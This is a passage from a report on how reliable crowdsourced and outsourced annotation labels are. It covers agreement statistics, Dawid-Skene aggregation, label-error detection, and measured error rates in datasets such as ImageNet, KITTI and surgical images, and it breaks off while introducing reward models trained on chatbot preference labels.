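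Majority voting also works poorly for things that people easily overlook. Suppose each annotator spots a hazard 60% of the time and raises a false alarm on 5% of safe items. A majority vote among three annotators finds only 65% of the hazards. Accepting a warning from any one of the three finds 94%, but increases false alarms from under 1% of safe items to 14%.

### Agreement corrected for chance

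Requesters rarely have reference labels for the whole dataset, so they often measure how much annotators agree. Raw agreement is misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose two annotators check 100 photographs for a rare road hazard. Both say "safe" on 90 and both say "unsafe" on 2. They disagree on the other 8, with each annotator saying "unsafe" on 4 of them.

They agree on 92% of the photographs. But each of them calls 94% of the photographs safe, so two people who handed out labels at random in those proportions would still agree on 0.94² + 0.06² = 88.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the annotators filled:

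κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.920 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) ≈ 0.29

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If each annotator had called half of the photographs unsafe, 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84. If the second annotator had clicked "safe" every time, raw agreement would have risen to 94% while kappa fell to zero.

Cohen's kappa compares two annotators who labelled the same items. Krippendorff's alpha also handles larger groups, missing labels and ordered scales, where a 4 is closer to a 5 than a 1 is. It starts from disagreement:

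α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement the annotators showed, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if all their labels were shuffled among the items. In the hazard example, Dₒ is 0.08 and Dₑ is about 0.113, so alpha is also 0.29.

No measure of agreement has become standard. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 22 published measures, many of them mathematically equivalent, and report that there is no settled threshold for a good score. Several of the people they interviewed knew that high agreement doesn't imply correct labels, but felt they had to reach it before others would accept their data. A low score is just as hard to interpret, because it can come from any of the five sources of trouble, including differences of opinion that are worth keeping.

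High agreement shows only that annotators are consistent with one another, since they may all have misread the same rule. In an experiment reported in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, three Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each of 400 short texts was consistent with a source passage. The researchers rejected nearly half of the submissions and had other workers redo them, but the answers still agreed barely more than chance would produce, with a multi-annotator kappa of 0.07. Of the texts that all three workers called consistent, 37.9% were inconsistent according to both the original labels and the corrected ones.

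That experiment deliberately used ordinary crowd workers with little screening, so better-selected annotators might do much better. The two experts who helped correct the labels, both from the research team, also disagreed often at first. On 222 disputed texts, their agreement (kappa) rose from 0.49 to 0.85 after they discussed their differences. In 69% of the changes, an expert who had called a text consistent accepted that it wasn't because the other had found an error. When labels are decided by vote, a person who finds such an error can easily be outvoted.

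### Test questions

Requesters mix test questions, which are items with known reference labels, into the ordinary work. Because these labels come from outside the crowd, comparing annotators' answers with them can expose a misreading that nearly all annotators share.

A short test separates good annotators from bad ones only roughly. Suppose there are ten test questions and the pass mark is eight. An annotator who is right 60% of the time passes with probability

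45 × 0.6⁸ × 0.4² + 10 × 0.6⁹ × 0.4 + 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.17

while one who is right 90% of the time passes about 93% of the time. If equal numbers of both kinds apply, about 15% of those who pass will be the weaker kind, and 7% of the good annotators will fail. Doubling the test to 20 questions with a pass mark of 16 lowers the weak annotators' chance of passing to 5% and raises the good ones' to 96%. But the requester has to pay for 20 answers from each annotator that add nothing to the dataset.

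These figures hold only if the test questions are as hard as the rest of the work. A requester will be tempted to choose clear cases, because those have undisputed answers. An annotator who labels every ordinary cyclist correctly could then pass without learning the rule about feet. Two of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees stressed that reference labels have to represent the whole concept, since unrepresentative ones will miss the same problems every time. A useful test for the driving dataset would therefore include the man with his shoe on the road.

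Hard test questions also risk penalizing annotators who followed the instructions, because the reference label may be wrong or the instructions may not support it. Requesters can find such questions by rechecking the reference label wherever most annotators who do well on everything else give a different answer. Annotators also trade advice in chat groups, so a requester who reuses questions for months may end up testing who has seen the answers.

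### Batch inspection

Requesters can also check finished work in batches. For *MultiWorldBench* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), annotators compared pairs of videos generated by AI models that simulate the game Minecraft. Each annotator first did 30 practice items, and the researchers discussed wrong or doubtful answers with them. During the main work, the researchers inspected a random 20% of each batch. If more than 10% of the inspected answers were wrong, a different annotator relabelled the whole batch.

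Xu and colleagues don't report how many batches failed, but the chance of failure can be estimated. A batch fails if the 20 inspected labels include at least three wrong ones. If 15 of a batch's 100 labels are wrong and the inspector makes no mistakes, the batch has about a 62% chance of failing. If it passes, most of its errors go into the dataset. A batch with only five wrong labels has about a 5% chance of being sent back.

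Inspecting more labels from each batch would make the result depend less on luck, but it wouldn't help if the inspector had misread the rule in the same way as the annotators.

### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

A majority vote gives every annotator equal weight. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates both the right labels and each annotator's reliability when no reference labels exist. *CrowdAgent* (2025) and *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) both set out its steps:

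1. Make a first estimate of each item's label. The usual starting point is the share of votes for each answer, so an item with two votes for "unsafe" and one for "safe" starts as 67% unsafe.
2. Treat those estimates as correct and work out an error table for each annotator. The table records how often the annotator says "safe" or "unsafe" when the item is probably safe, and how often when it is probably unsafe. Also estimate how common each label is.
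3. Use the tables to estimate every item's label again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that item i has the true label k is proportional to

πₖ × θ₁(k, l₁) × θ₂(k, l₂) × θ₃(k, l₃) × …

where πₖ is how common label k is, and θ₁(k, l₁) is the first annotator's chance of giving the answer l₁ when the truth is k.

Suppose 10% of photographs are unsafe. Ana flags 90% of unsafe photographs and 2% of safe ones. Ben and Carla are less observant, and each flags 40% of unsafe photographs and 1% of safe ones. On one photograph Ana says "unsafe" while Ben and Carla say "safe". The two possibilities score:

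- Unsafe: 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0324
- Safe: 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0176

The probability that the photograph is unsafe is therefore 0.0324 / (0.0324 + 0.0176), or about 65%, even though the majority labelled it safe. Ben and Carla miss most hazards, so their "safe" labels are weak evidence.

Multiplying the chances together is valid only if annotators err independently once the true label is fixed, as *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) states. Otherwise, the result can be badly overconfident. Suppose five annotators, each right 80% of the time, give the same answer to a yes-or-no question where both answers were equally likely beforehand. The formula gives their answer a 99.9% chance of being correct. If they all copied it from one chatbot that is right 80% of the time, the actual chance is only 80%.

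When most annotators misread a rule in the same way, the algorithm treats their answer as correct. It then rates the annotators who read the rule correctly as unreliable and gives their labels less weight in the next round. Known labels can help prevent this, but only if they include the cases that annotators misread. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), where the two "annotators" were language models, used 400 human labels to set the starting error tables.

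Later methods change what the algorithm estimates. GLAD (2009) estimates each item's difficulty as well as each annotator's ability. The chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)), where α is the annotator's ability and β is higher for easier items. An annotator with an ability of 2 would be right 88% of the time on an item with β = 1, but only 55% of the time on one with β = 0.1. MACE (2013) assumes that each answer is either competent or noise, which helps identify spammers, according to *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026).

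*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation in which Dawid-Skene recovered the true label 6 to 7 percentage points more often than a majority vote did. The advantage shrank to between 3 and 3.5 points when no annotators were deliberately wrong, and grew to roughly 9 to 11 points when annotators missed positive cases more often than they raised false alarms. The advantage is probably smaller in practice, because the simulated annotators voted independently, as the algorithm assumes.

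In the same simulation, a simpler kind of trust score rose each time an annotator agreed with the consensus. Experts and mediocre annotators both agreed often enough to reach the maximum, so the score no longer distinguished between them.

### Deciding how many labels to buy

Each extra vote costs as much as the first but usually improves accuracy by less. To keep the majority's error rate at or below 1%, a requester needs 13 independent votes per item if each annotator is wrong 20% of the time, but only five if each is wrong 10%. Clearer instructions that halved individual errors would therefore save eight labels per item.

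Items also differ in how many votes they need, so buying the same number for each wastes money. Liao and colleagues tested a more selective method on 32,741 figures cropped from the EuroCity Persons street scenes. A pool of 94 annotators answered six yes-or-no questions about each figure, such as whether it was on a bicycle, and each question got between five and twelve answers. The project collected more than a million answers, at an average of 0.9 seconds each. Of these, 4.2% differed from the majority or were "can't solve".

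The researchers then replayed the recorded work and cancelled answers that looked unnecessary. After the first 36 hours, a statistical model used the record of each annotator and each picture to predict whether the next planned answer would end up in the minority. If that seemed likely enough, the method cancelled the answer. It did so only when the question already had at least three answers and fewer than a fifth of them dissented.

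With the model updated every hour, the method removed 35% of the repeated answers, or about 92 hours of work, and left more than 99.9% of the majority labels unchanged. Cancelling the same share of answers at random changed more of those labels.

The comparison used the majority label from the full set of votes rather than the correct answer, so if most annotators had misread a question, the method would have kept their mistake at lower cost. The method also cancels the answers most likely to differ from the majority, though the safeguard protects questions on which annotators have already disagreed visibly.

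The savings would affect annotators unevenly. At the 35% level, nine of the 87 annotators still working after the first 36 hours would have lost more than half of their remaining work. For people paid per answer, that would be a large cut in income, based partly on a prediction that others would disagree with them.

Other studies compare buying another label for an already labelled item with buying a first label for a new one. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tried to predict how a whole panel would label emotions in three collections of conversations. The second additional label on an item reduced uncertainty only a third to two fifths as much as the first. Spreading a fixed budget over more items gave better predictions at all 15 budget levels tested. Spreading labels this way suits a requester who wants to know the range of opinion across a large collection, but not one who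 needs each label to be right.

*An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026) found that, with real crowd labels for news articles, methods that bought several labels per item tended to beat methods that trusted the single best annotator. Repeated labels may be too expensive when the annotators are medical specialists or lawyers. For such cases, *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) proposes choosing the most suitable annotator for each item and buying only one label. The requester then has no second label that could show the annotator was the wrong choice.

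### Searching a finished dataset for errors

Software can search a labelled dataset for labels that don't fit the rest. In confident learning, one of the best-known methods, the developer trains several models, each on part of the data, so that every item gets a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on its label. For each class, the software calculates the models' average confidence in that class across the items labelled with it. If this average is 80% for "pedestrian" and the prediction for an item labelled "rider" is 90% "pedestrian", the software counts the item as a likely error. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) explains how to use these counts to estimate how many labels of each class are wrong.

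The method appears to work well in tests with planted errors. In *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026), the confident-learning tool Cleanlab found 90% to 94% of the wrong labels planted in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and 53% to 72% of its flags were correct. On handwritten digits, both figures were at least 95%. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tested a newer check that needs only one trained model. On average over 11 settings, 94% of that check's flags were correct, compared with 85% for confident learning.

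Real errors are harder to find. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) studied a dataset of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies. The dataset sorts the pages into 16 categories, but its creators never published definitions of them, so Larson and Leach wrote their own and reviewed every page. They found about 10.5% of the labels wrong, ranging from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. Confident learning underestimated the error rate in the test set by a factor of two to six, and with its default settings it found fewer than a quarter of the wrong labels.

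The likely reason is that real errors follow patterns, which models learn. The best reported accuracy on this dataset is 98.8%. If a tenth of the test labels are wrong, a model can score that highly only by reproducing about nine in ten of the wrong labels. About 35% of the test pages also have a near-duplicate in the training data, which helps models match the test labels. Software that flags labels that differ from a model's prediction will miss the wrong labels that the model reproduces. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of categories that nobody had defined when the labels were made.

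### Language models as checkers

A language model that hasn't been trained on a dataset's labels is less likely to have learned that dataset's particular mistakes. In 2024, *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* gave four models, including GPT-4, four differently worded prompts each. It averaged the resulting probabilities and flagged items where the models favoured a different answer from the original label. In a sample of 160 items from each of four datasets, experts then reviewed every disagreement without seeing the original label or the models' answer.

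Rechecking showed that between 6% and 21% of the labels were wrong. One passage named Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee in 2016, but the original label marked the statement that she was the nominee that year as inconsistent with the passage. When the models disagreed with a label with more than 95% confidence, the label was wrong over two thirds of the time. The true error rates may be higher, because nobody rechecked items on which the models agreed with the original label.

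Those models are now old, and later studies have had very mixed results. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied item response theory to 114 models' answers to seven sets of test questions. This method, which comes from the analysis of exams, estimates the models' ability and the questions' difficulty together. A question that strong models miss more often than weak ones may therefore be faulty. Of the questions that Land's method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest.

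A simpler test did much worse on cybersecurity questions. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged a question whenever at least half of the models agreed on an answer that differed from the official one. A model with access to authoritative sources then checked the flags, and only 23.8% of those it checked were label errors. Models, like annotators, often share a misconception, so their agreement doesn't prove that the official answer is wrong.

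Language models can also accept wrong labels too readily. *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026) reports a test on 500 Amazon listings, some with the wrong brand. A language model found 84% of the errors, and 83% of its flags were correct. Most of its mistakes came from accepting unfamiliar publisher names as plausible. A crude rule that flagged every listing whose title lacked the manufacturer's name found all the errors, but 44% of its flags were false alarms.

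### How many test labels are wrong

ImageNet shows how much an estimated error rate depends on how the labels are checked. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) cites an estimate of about 20% for ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs, from a project that combined confident learning with five Mechanical Turk workers per image. A 2020 relabelling, in which people accepted or rejected classes proposed by models, gave an estimate of 15.7%. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), annotators labelled the images from scratch by drawing boxes around the objects they noticed. Judged against their labels, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong.

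These last two rates come from *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026), which also reports that the two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the photographs. Even a careful recheck may therefore not settle whether a label is right.

Guo then ran 66 image classifiers on the photographs. All 66 disagreed with the label on the same 1,892 photographs, and the label was wrong in 61% of those for which the relabelling gave a clear verdict. Researchers often build "hard" tests from images that models fail, so they collect wrong labels along with difficult pictures. But the 1,892 photographs contain only about a fifth of all the wrong labels in the set. At least one classifier agreed with each of the other wrong labels.

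Two models that can interpret images did poorly at finding labelling errors in one such hard test, ImageNet-A. They found errors in 4% of the images, while a person who labelled a sample without seeing the original labels estimated the rate at 10%.

Error rates are even higher in some specialised data. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) checked two datasets that translate English sentences into formal logic and found errors in about 42% of the items. Correcting them raised the scores of leading language models by 11 to 23 percentage points.

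| Test data | Task | Labels found wrong | Basis of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs in ten classes | 0.8% | Most common answer of about 50 people per image |
| Four text datasets from the 2024 study | Whether a text fits its source | 6% to 21% | Expert review where models disagreed with the label |
| RVL-CDIP | Scanned pages in 16 categories | About 10.5% (whole dataset) | Review of every page against new definitions |
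| ImageNet | Photographs in 1,000 classes | 11.1% or 15.7% | Two separate relabellings |
| FOLIO and MALLS | Sentences translated into logic | About 42% | Human check of 275 and 100 items |

Wrong test labels can also change which model appears best. In the 2024 study, a small model called DeBERTa-v3 fell from second place to eighth out of nine after the researchers corrected the labels, while GPT-4 rose from third to first. The effect is sometimes smaller. Of the ImageNet images in a test called ImageNet-Hard, 32% had no correct label among the accepted answers, but scoring the whole set against the classes people found in the images changed the best model's accuracy by only about one point.

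A requester can't work out how many errors remain from a list of flagged items, because the list leaves out any errors the software missed. To estimate that number, someone also has to recheck a random sample of labels. If 40 labels in a random 400 are wrong, the error rate is about 10%, give or take three points. If the software had flagged 25 of those 40, it probably finds a little over 60% of the errors. The people who recheck the sample need to know what the requester meant by each rule.

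## How reliable outsourced labels are for driving and medical images

European carmakers often buy the software that recognises pedestrians, vehicles and road signs from a supplier, which may buy its labels from an annotation company. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues studied this supply chain in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025). They held 19 interviews with 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes in Europe and the UK. The companies included a carmaker, suppliers of safety software and an annotation company.

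The researchers sorted the problems experts described into 18 error types. Six concern completeness, such as rare situations that nobody labelled. Five concern accuracy, such as wrong classes and badly drawn boxes, and seven concern consistency, such as annotators reading the same rule differently. Some of the 18, such as a lack of common standards, are causes of labelling errors rather than errors themselves. The researchers left out problems that came up three times or fewer. Because the list is based on what experts believe goes wrong, it doesn't measure how many labels are wrong.

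### Problems that outsourcing makes worse

A quality expert at the annotation company said the most striking gap was the lack of feedback. Teams can't adjust their approach during a job, so "mistakes get repeated". A machine-learning expert at a software supplier said annotators often don't know why they are labelling something, and that they say they could do better if they knew what the labels would train. A university researcher said carmakers' requirements pass through several companies, and the instructions are "incomplete or altered" when they reach annotators.

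Suppliers may alter instructions for good reasons. An expert at the annotation company said it often revises clients' guidelines because annotators shouldn't have to read 140 pages, but shortening them means someone has to decide which rules to cut. Details can also get lost when the work stays in-house, since internal teams pass them on in meetings and then forget them, according to an expert at the carmaker.

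Suppose a carmaker wants the box around a van to include a ladder that sticks out a metre behind it. The software supplier shortens this instruction to "box the whole vehicle", and annotators leave out the ladder. A model trained on their boxes learns that vans end at the rear doors. It still scores well because the supplier tests it on images labelled under the same rule. But the car's emergency braking function measures the gap to the rear of the predicted box, so it overestimates the gap by a metre. A testing expert at a real carmaker similarly warned that underestimating an object's size causes problems in collision avoidance.

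### How many labels in driving datasets are wrong

The error rate found by relabelling a dataset depends heavily on what counts as an error. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) relabelled the pedestrians in 1,497 images from KITTI, a widely used set of street scenes from 2012. They counted a pedestrian as missing if no original box touched the new one, and an original box as misplaced if its overlap with the new one was below 0.5. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box 70 pixels wide would count as misplaced if it were 24 pixels too far to one side.

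The original labels contained 896 pedestrians. By default, the team counted another 228 with no box and 156 with a misplaced one. The broadest count, which included tiny figures and regions that KITTI's creators had deliberately left unlabelled, came to 862 errors. That is 49% by the team's formula, which divides the errors by the sum of the errors and the original boxes. Leaving out those regions, figures under 25 pixels tall and doubtful cases reduced the count to 206, or just under 19%. The paper presents this as the minimum, but its table also gives a count of 129 errors, or about 13%, for figures at least 40 pixels tall.

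Relabelling can also make a dataset worse. Less thorough versions of the process introduced more errors than they removed. The thorough version took nearly four minutes of work per box and missed only about 0.5% of pedestrians in a sample of 200 images. Three of the six researchers work for Quality Match, which sells this kind of checking.

In September 2026, Penquitt and colleagues published the larger study, which divided the work of finding, boxing and naming objects into stages done by different annotators. It covered two sets of street scenes, KITTI and Cityscapes, and two collections of everyday photographs, COCO and Pascal VOC. The broad count includes every object that annotators thought more likely than not to belong to its class. The strict count includes only objects at least 40 pixels tall on which annotators largely agreed. All figures are percentages of the number of original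 labels.

| Dataset | Missing, broad | Missing, strict | Misplaced, broad | Misplaced, strict | Wrong class, broad | Wrong class, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 57.4% | 2.4% | 18.1% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Cityscapes | 8.4% | 3.6% | 3.8% | 2.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| COCO | 44.1% | 7.3% | 21.0% | 9.5% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Pascal VOC | 11.6% | 2.4% | 7.0% | 4.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Penquitt and colleagues conclude that missing labels are the main problem in all four datasets. Their broad count supports this, but in their strict count, misplaced boxes outnumber missing ones in every dataset except Cityscapes. Most of the objects missing labels in KITTI were small, doubtful or in regions its creators had chosen to ignore. Labels seem to be missing more often for KITTI's pedestrians than for its other objects. The 2025 audit, which used similarly strict rules, found 83 missing pedestrians,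 equal to 9% of the number originally labelled.

Reviewers who checked 600 KITTI images estimated that the original labels left out 41.5% of all visible objects and the new ones 11.6%. Relabelling didn't measurably reduce the share of labels with the wrong class, which was about 3.5% in both versions.

Cars also go unlabelled. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) describes a separate correction of 97 KITTI images, which added 430 boxes to the original 566 and removed 41. All but five of the new boxes were around cars, most of them far away, largely hidden or cut off by the edge of the image.

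None of these figures measures the effect of outsourcing. KITTI's creators used their own labelling tool, and nobody relabelled the same scenes in-house for comparison. There is less evidence on labels from commercial suppliers. *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) says that specialised companies such as Scale AI labelled datasets including nuScenes and Lyft Level 5, and calls the results high quality. Labelling nuScenes took about 7,937 hours and cost $100,000, or $12.60 an hour.

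Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022) judged the Lyft labels less favourably in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*. They found errors in 32 of 46 scenes, including an unlabelled truck within 25 metres of the car. That is 70% of the scenes, not 70% of the labels, since each scene contains many objects over many frames. Some of the researchers worked at Toyota Research Institute. They write that their organisation has experts audit vendors' labels but can't afford to have every label checked.

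### Boxes in the wrong place at high speed

Some errors would remain however careful the annotator was. A rotating lidar takes about a tenth of a second to scan its surroundings, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels three metres. The laser may therefore hit the car well before or after the moment the label is supposed to describe. Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, think that annotators fitted boxes to the points they saw without allowing for this delay.

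The team used each moving object's path and the time of each laser point to calculate where the object should have been. In ten sequences from each of three datasets, the original boxes were off by up to 2.5 metres. Most of the error was along the direction of travel, and it tended to grow with speed. Boxes around nearby objects were as inaccurate as those around distant ones.

The team measured those errors against positions it had calculated itself, not an independent record of where the vehicles were. The ten sequences from Argoverse 2, one of the public datasets, were the fastest in it, so the average error across the whole dataset is probably smaller. But the explanation for the errors is convincing, and more annotators wouldn't help, because they would all draw the same box around the same points. The requester has to give them a tool that corrects for movement.

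### What corrected labels did to model scores

Penquitt and colleagues scored six detectors against both the original and the corrected labels. The first three models in the table were trained on each dataset's original labels. The other three are general models that detect objects named in a text prompt. Scores are average precision, from 0 to 100.

| Model | KITTI, original | KITTI, corrected | Cityscapes, original | Cityscapes, corrected |
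|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | 78.5 | 27.3 | 38.2 | 42.5 |
| YOLOv8-L | 74.7 | 26.7 | 38.1 | 44.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 65.3 | 26.7 | 35.9 | 41.0 |
| Grounding DINO | 29.2 | 39.4 | 34.2 | 43.8 |
| YOLOv8-World | 19.9 | 24.4 | 24.1 | 30.4 |
| OWL-ViT | 9.3 | 9.6 | 11.6 | 13.8 |

The researchers scored the same models in each column and changed only the labels. On KITTI, the scores of the models trained on its labels fell by more than half. These models had probably learned to ignore the same objects as the original annotators, which counted as errors under the corrected labels. The general models scored higher, probably because some of their "false alarms" had been real objects without a label.

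The paper's claim that model rankings remained largely stable is fair for COCO and Pascal VOC, where Grounding DINO came first both times. But on KITTI it rose from fourth place to first, so a developer would have chosen a different model. Part of the change comes from scoring the models on objects that KITTI's annotators were never asked to label, so mistakes do not explain the whole drop.

To test the effect of misplaced boxes, Justo Miro and colleagues randomly shifted the boxes in Argoverse 2's test data by distances similar to the errors they had measured. A leading detector's average precision fell from 30.5 to 26.0. This 4.5-point drop is larger than the detector's 2.3-point lead over its closest rival, so errors of this size could hide real differences between models. The true effect could be larger or smaller, because the experiment treated the original boxes as correct and added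 random errors, while real errors tend to point the same way.

Software finds only some of these errors. On KITTI, the best method that Penquitt and colleagues tested found 62% of the label errors in the broad count, and 57% of its flags were correct. On Cityscapes, the figures were 44% and 28%. This method ranked the detector's unmatched boxes by the detector's confidence, and it beat three tools designed to find label errors.

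### Annotation companies and their internal checks

*Quality Assured* tested whether an annotation company's own checks improve its labels for medical images. It extended the earlier experiment that used three sets of instructions for outlining surgical instruments, with the same kinds of provider and apparently the same 708 crowd workers. Its comparison of companies with Mechanical Turk therefore does not independently confirm the earlier one. In total, 924 annotators and 34 quality checkers produced 57,648 outlined images.

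An engineer inspected the images and judged about 20% of those from Mechanical Turk to be spam, meaning deliberately worthless work submitted for the money. The four companies delivered no spam. Each company also had more than twice Mechanical Turk's share of images without a severe error, such as a missed instrument.

The companies also charged less, between 24.5% and 81.5% of what the same images cost on Mechanical Turk. The median company was 61% cheaper, even with its checkers included. These figures come from a single project, and the researchers couldn't publish the actual prices. They had also required unusually experienced crowd workers and tried to pay them fairly, so a requester who did neither might have spent less on the crowd.

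At each company, checkers reviewed every image and could correct the outlines before delivery, but these checks achieved very little. The table compares the rate of severe errors before and after the checks with the rate for unchecked work when the annotators' instructions included pictures.

| Company | Short text, before check | Short text, after check | Text with pictures, before check |
|---|---|---|---|
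| 1 | 18% | 17% | 10% |
| 2 | 22% | 28% | 14% |
| 3 | 21% | 19% | 16% |
| 4 | 18% | 17% | 9% |

At Company 2, the check made the results worse. Better instructions helped at all four companies, and checking added at most four percentage points more. More editing did not mean better outlines. Company 1's checkers changed about one image in three, compared with one in ten at Company 4, but Company 4 produced better outlines with both of the longer sets of instructions.

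The likely reason is that the checkers worked from the same instructions as the annotators and shared their misreadings. The researchers also declined to answer the companies' questions about the instructions, because an answer could have given one company an advantage. The companies therefore went without the kind of feedback that Saeeda and colleagues' experts also lacked. Checkers who can ask the requester what a rule means may well achieve more.

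Checks did help with some images, such as those with dark, overlapping or partly hidden instruments. A requester who can afford to check only some images could choose those.

### Crowds compared with medical specialists

Crowds have matched specialists on some medical tasks. *Quality Assured* cites Irshad and colleagues, who found that crowd workers could mark cell nuclei in tissue images as well as experts. It also cites two more recent comparisons in which people using game-like apps labelled lung ultrasound scans or identified features of skin lesions about as well as specialists.

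In another attempt in 2016, Cheplygina and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to mark airways in chest scans, but up to 67.8% of the annotations were unusable.

Recognising a nucleus is probably easier for a newcomer to learn from a few pictures than tracing an airway through a grey scan. But the studies differ in their workers, software and payment as well as their images, so they can't show which of these caused their results to differ.

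How the requester processes a crowd's answers also affects how reliable the labels are. In the blood-cell experiment by Epping and colleagues, combining and correcting people's probability estimates sharply reduced the number of missed cancerous cells.

### A crowd of seven

*RiskCueBench*, a 2026 test of whether models can predict danger, contains 1,648 videos of protests, fires, car crashes and ship collisions. The paper describes its annotators as Mechanical Turk workers and trained internal annotators. According to an appendix, only seven people remained after a strict entry test, whose requirements included over 90% agreement with experts on times and on written descriptions of the danger.

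Those seven had little in common with the open crowd that produced 20% spam in the surgical study. The researchers recruited them through crowdsourcing, but a small group selected for agreeing with experts is closer to an annotation company's team. Their labels may be very good, but they are weak evidence that ordinary crowd workers can do such work, and they don't represent how the public perceives danger. If each video had one annotator, each person labelled about 235 videos on average, and one person's misreading of a rule could affect a seventh of the dataset.

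The paper's figures on agreement are also confusing. Its main text says crowd labels agreed 100% with internal experts' labels on whether a video showed a risk. The appendix attributes the same 100% to two undergraduates, who had three hours of training and labelled 20 videos. Someone who mislabels one video in ten would still label all 20 correctly about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰).

Modest labelling errors wouldn't change the benchmark's main finding, because people scored 0.98 on its measure of accuracy and the best model only 0.69. Readers could still judge the labels better if the paper reported how many workers took the entry test, how many labels each video received and who checked those labels.

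### When a model averages out mistakes

Whether a model can average out labelling mistakes depends on how often annotators make them on similar items. Suppose a model sorts figures into pedestrians and other objects, and learns how often annotators call similar figures pedestrians. That share is

q = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

where p is the true share of pedestrians among those figures, a is the share of pedestrians that annotators miss, and b is the share of other objects that they wrongly call pedestrians. If the figures are all pedestrians and annotators miss 10% of them, q is 90%. The model is less confident than it should be but still gives the right answer.

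If annotators miss 60% of mostly hidden pedestrians, q falls to 40%, and the model will treat these pedestrians as background. Collecting ten times as much data with the same rate of omissions only makes the model's wrong predictions more confident.

*Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection* (2025) added errors to training labels and found that missing labels hurt a model's score more than false or badly drawn boxes. At two levels of error, missing labels reduced the score by 17% and 38% on the driving dataset KITTI, and by 18% and 34% on BDD, another driving dataset. Deliberately added errors may be a poor guide to real ones, which are concentrated among small and hidden objects.

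According to *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023), small amounts of noise in the training labels can help a model cope with new data, especially when the labels don't otherwise record uncertainty. The benefit applies only to training and doesn't justify leaving known errors in place.

Training data contains few examples of rare hazards, so random labelling errors are less likely to average out. If annotators are wrong at random 20% of the time, the chance that most labels are wrong is about 6% for five pictures of a rare hazard, but almost zero for a hundred. Errors on rare hazards are also less likely to be random, because people tend to overlook things they seldom see.

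In a test set, missing labels can make the worse model score higher. Suppose a test set shows 20 people in wheelchairs and annotators missed four of them. One model finds only the 16 labelled people, while another finds all 20. The first gets a perfect score and the second gets four false alarms, so a developer who trusts the scores will choose the model that misses people in wheelchairs. Adding test images won't correct this if annotators keep missing the same kinds of people. A requester with a limited budget should therefore do most of its checking on the test set and on rare hazards.

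### Lower scores and accidents

These studies measured damage to model scores, and none of them traces an accident to a wrong label. Kang and colleagues regard missing labels as a safety risk and warn that errors in perception could lead a vehicle to hit a pedestrian. The experts in Saeeda and colleagues' study describe how errors could affect a vehicle but give no case in which they did.

A lower score doesn't necessarily mean more crashes, because a car that misses a pedestrian in one frame can detect them in the next, or another sensor may detect them. But a detector that has learned to ignore a certain kind of road user may miss them in every frame, and a test set that also leaves them out wouldn't reveal the problem.

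To trace a crash to wrong labels, an investigator would need the car's recording, the exact version of the model and the labels that trained it. The investigator would then have to retrain the model with corrected labels and show that it now detects what it had missed. Justo Miro and colleagues left retraining on a fully corrected dataset to future work. Experts in Saeeda and colleagues' study also complained that there were few records of how annotators had made and checked their labels. The lack of any accident traced to wrong labels is therefore weak evidence that they have never contributed to one.

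## How reliable crowd labels are for harmful content and chatbot behaviour

Developers train chatbots on annotators' judgements about which of two answers is better and whether an answer is harmful, even though sensible people often disagree on these questions. This makes mistakes much harder to define than in a task like drawing boxes, where an annotator can put a box in the wrong place.

### From one mark to a trained chatbot

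Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they have stopped taking their blood pressure tablets because they feel fine. Answer A explains that people with high blood pressure usually feel fine and advises calling the doctor. Answer B praises the user for listening to their body. An annotator marks the better answer.

The developer uses many such marks to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score r. The usual formula for the chance that an annotator prefers A is

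P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

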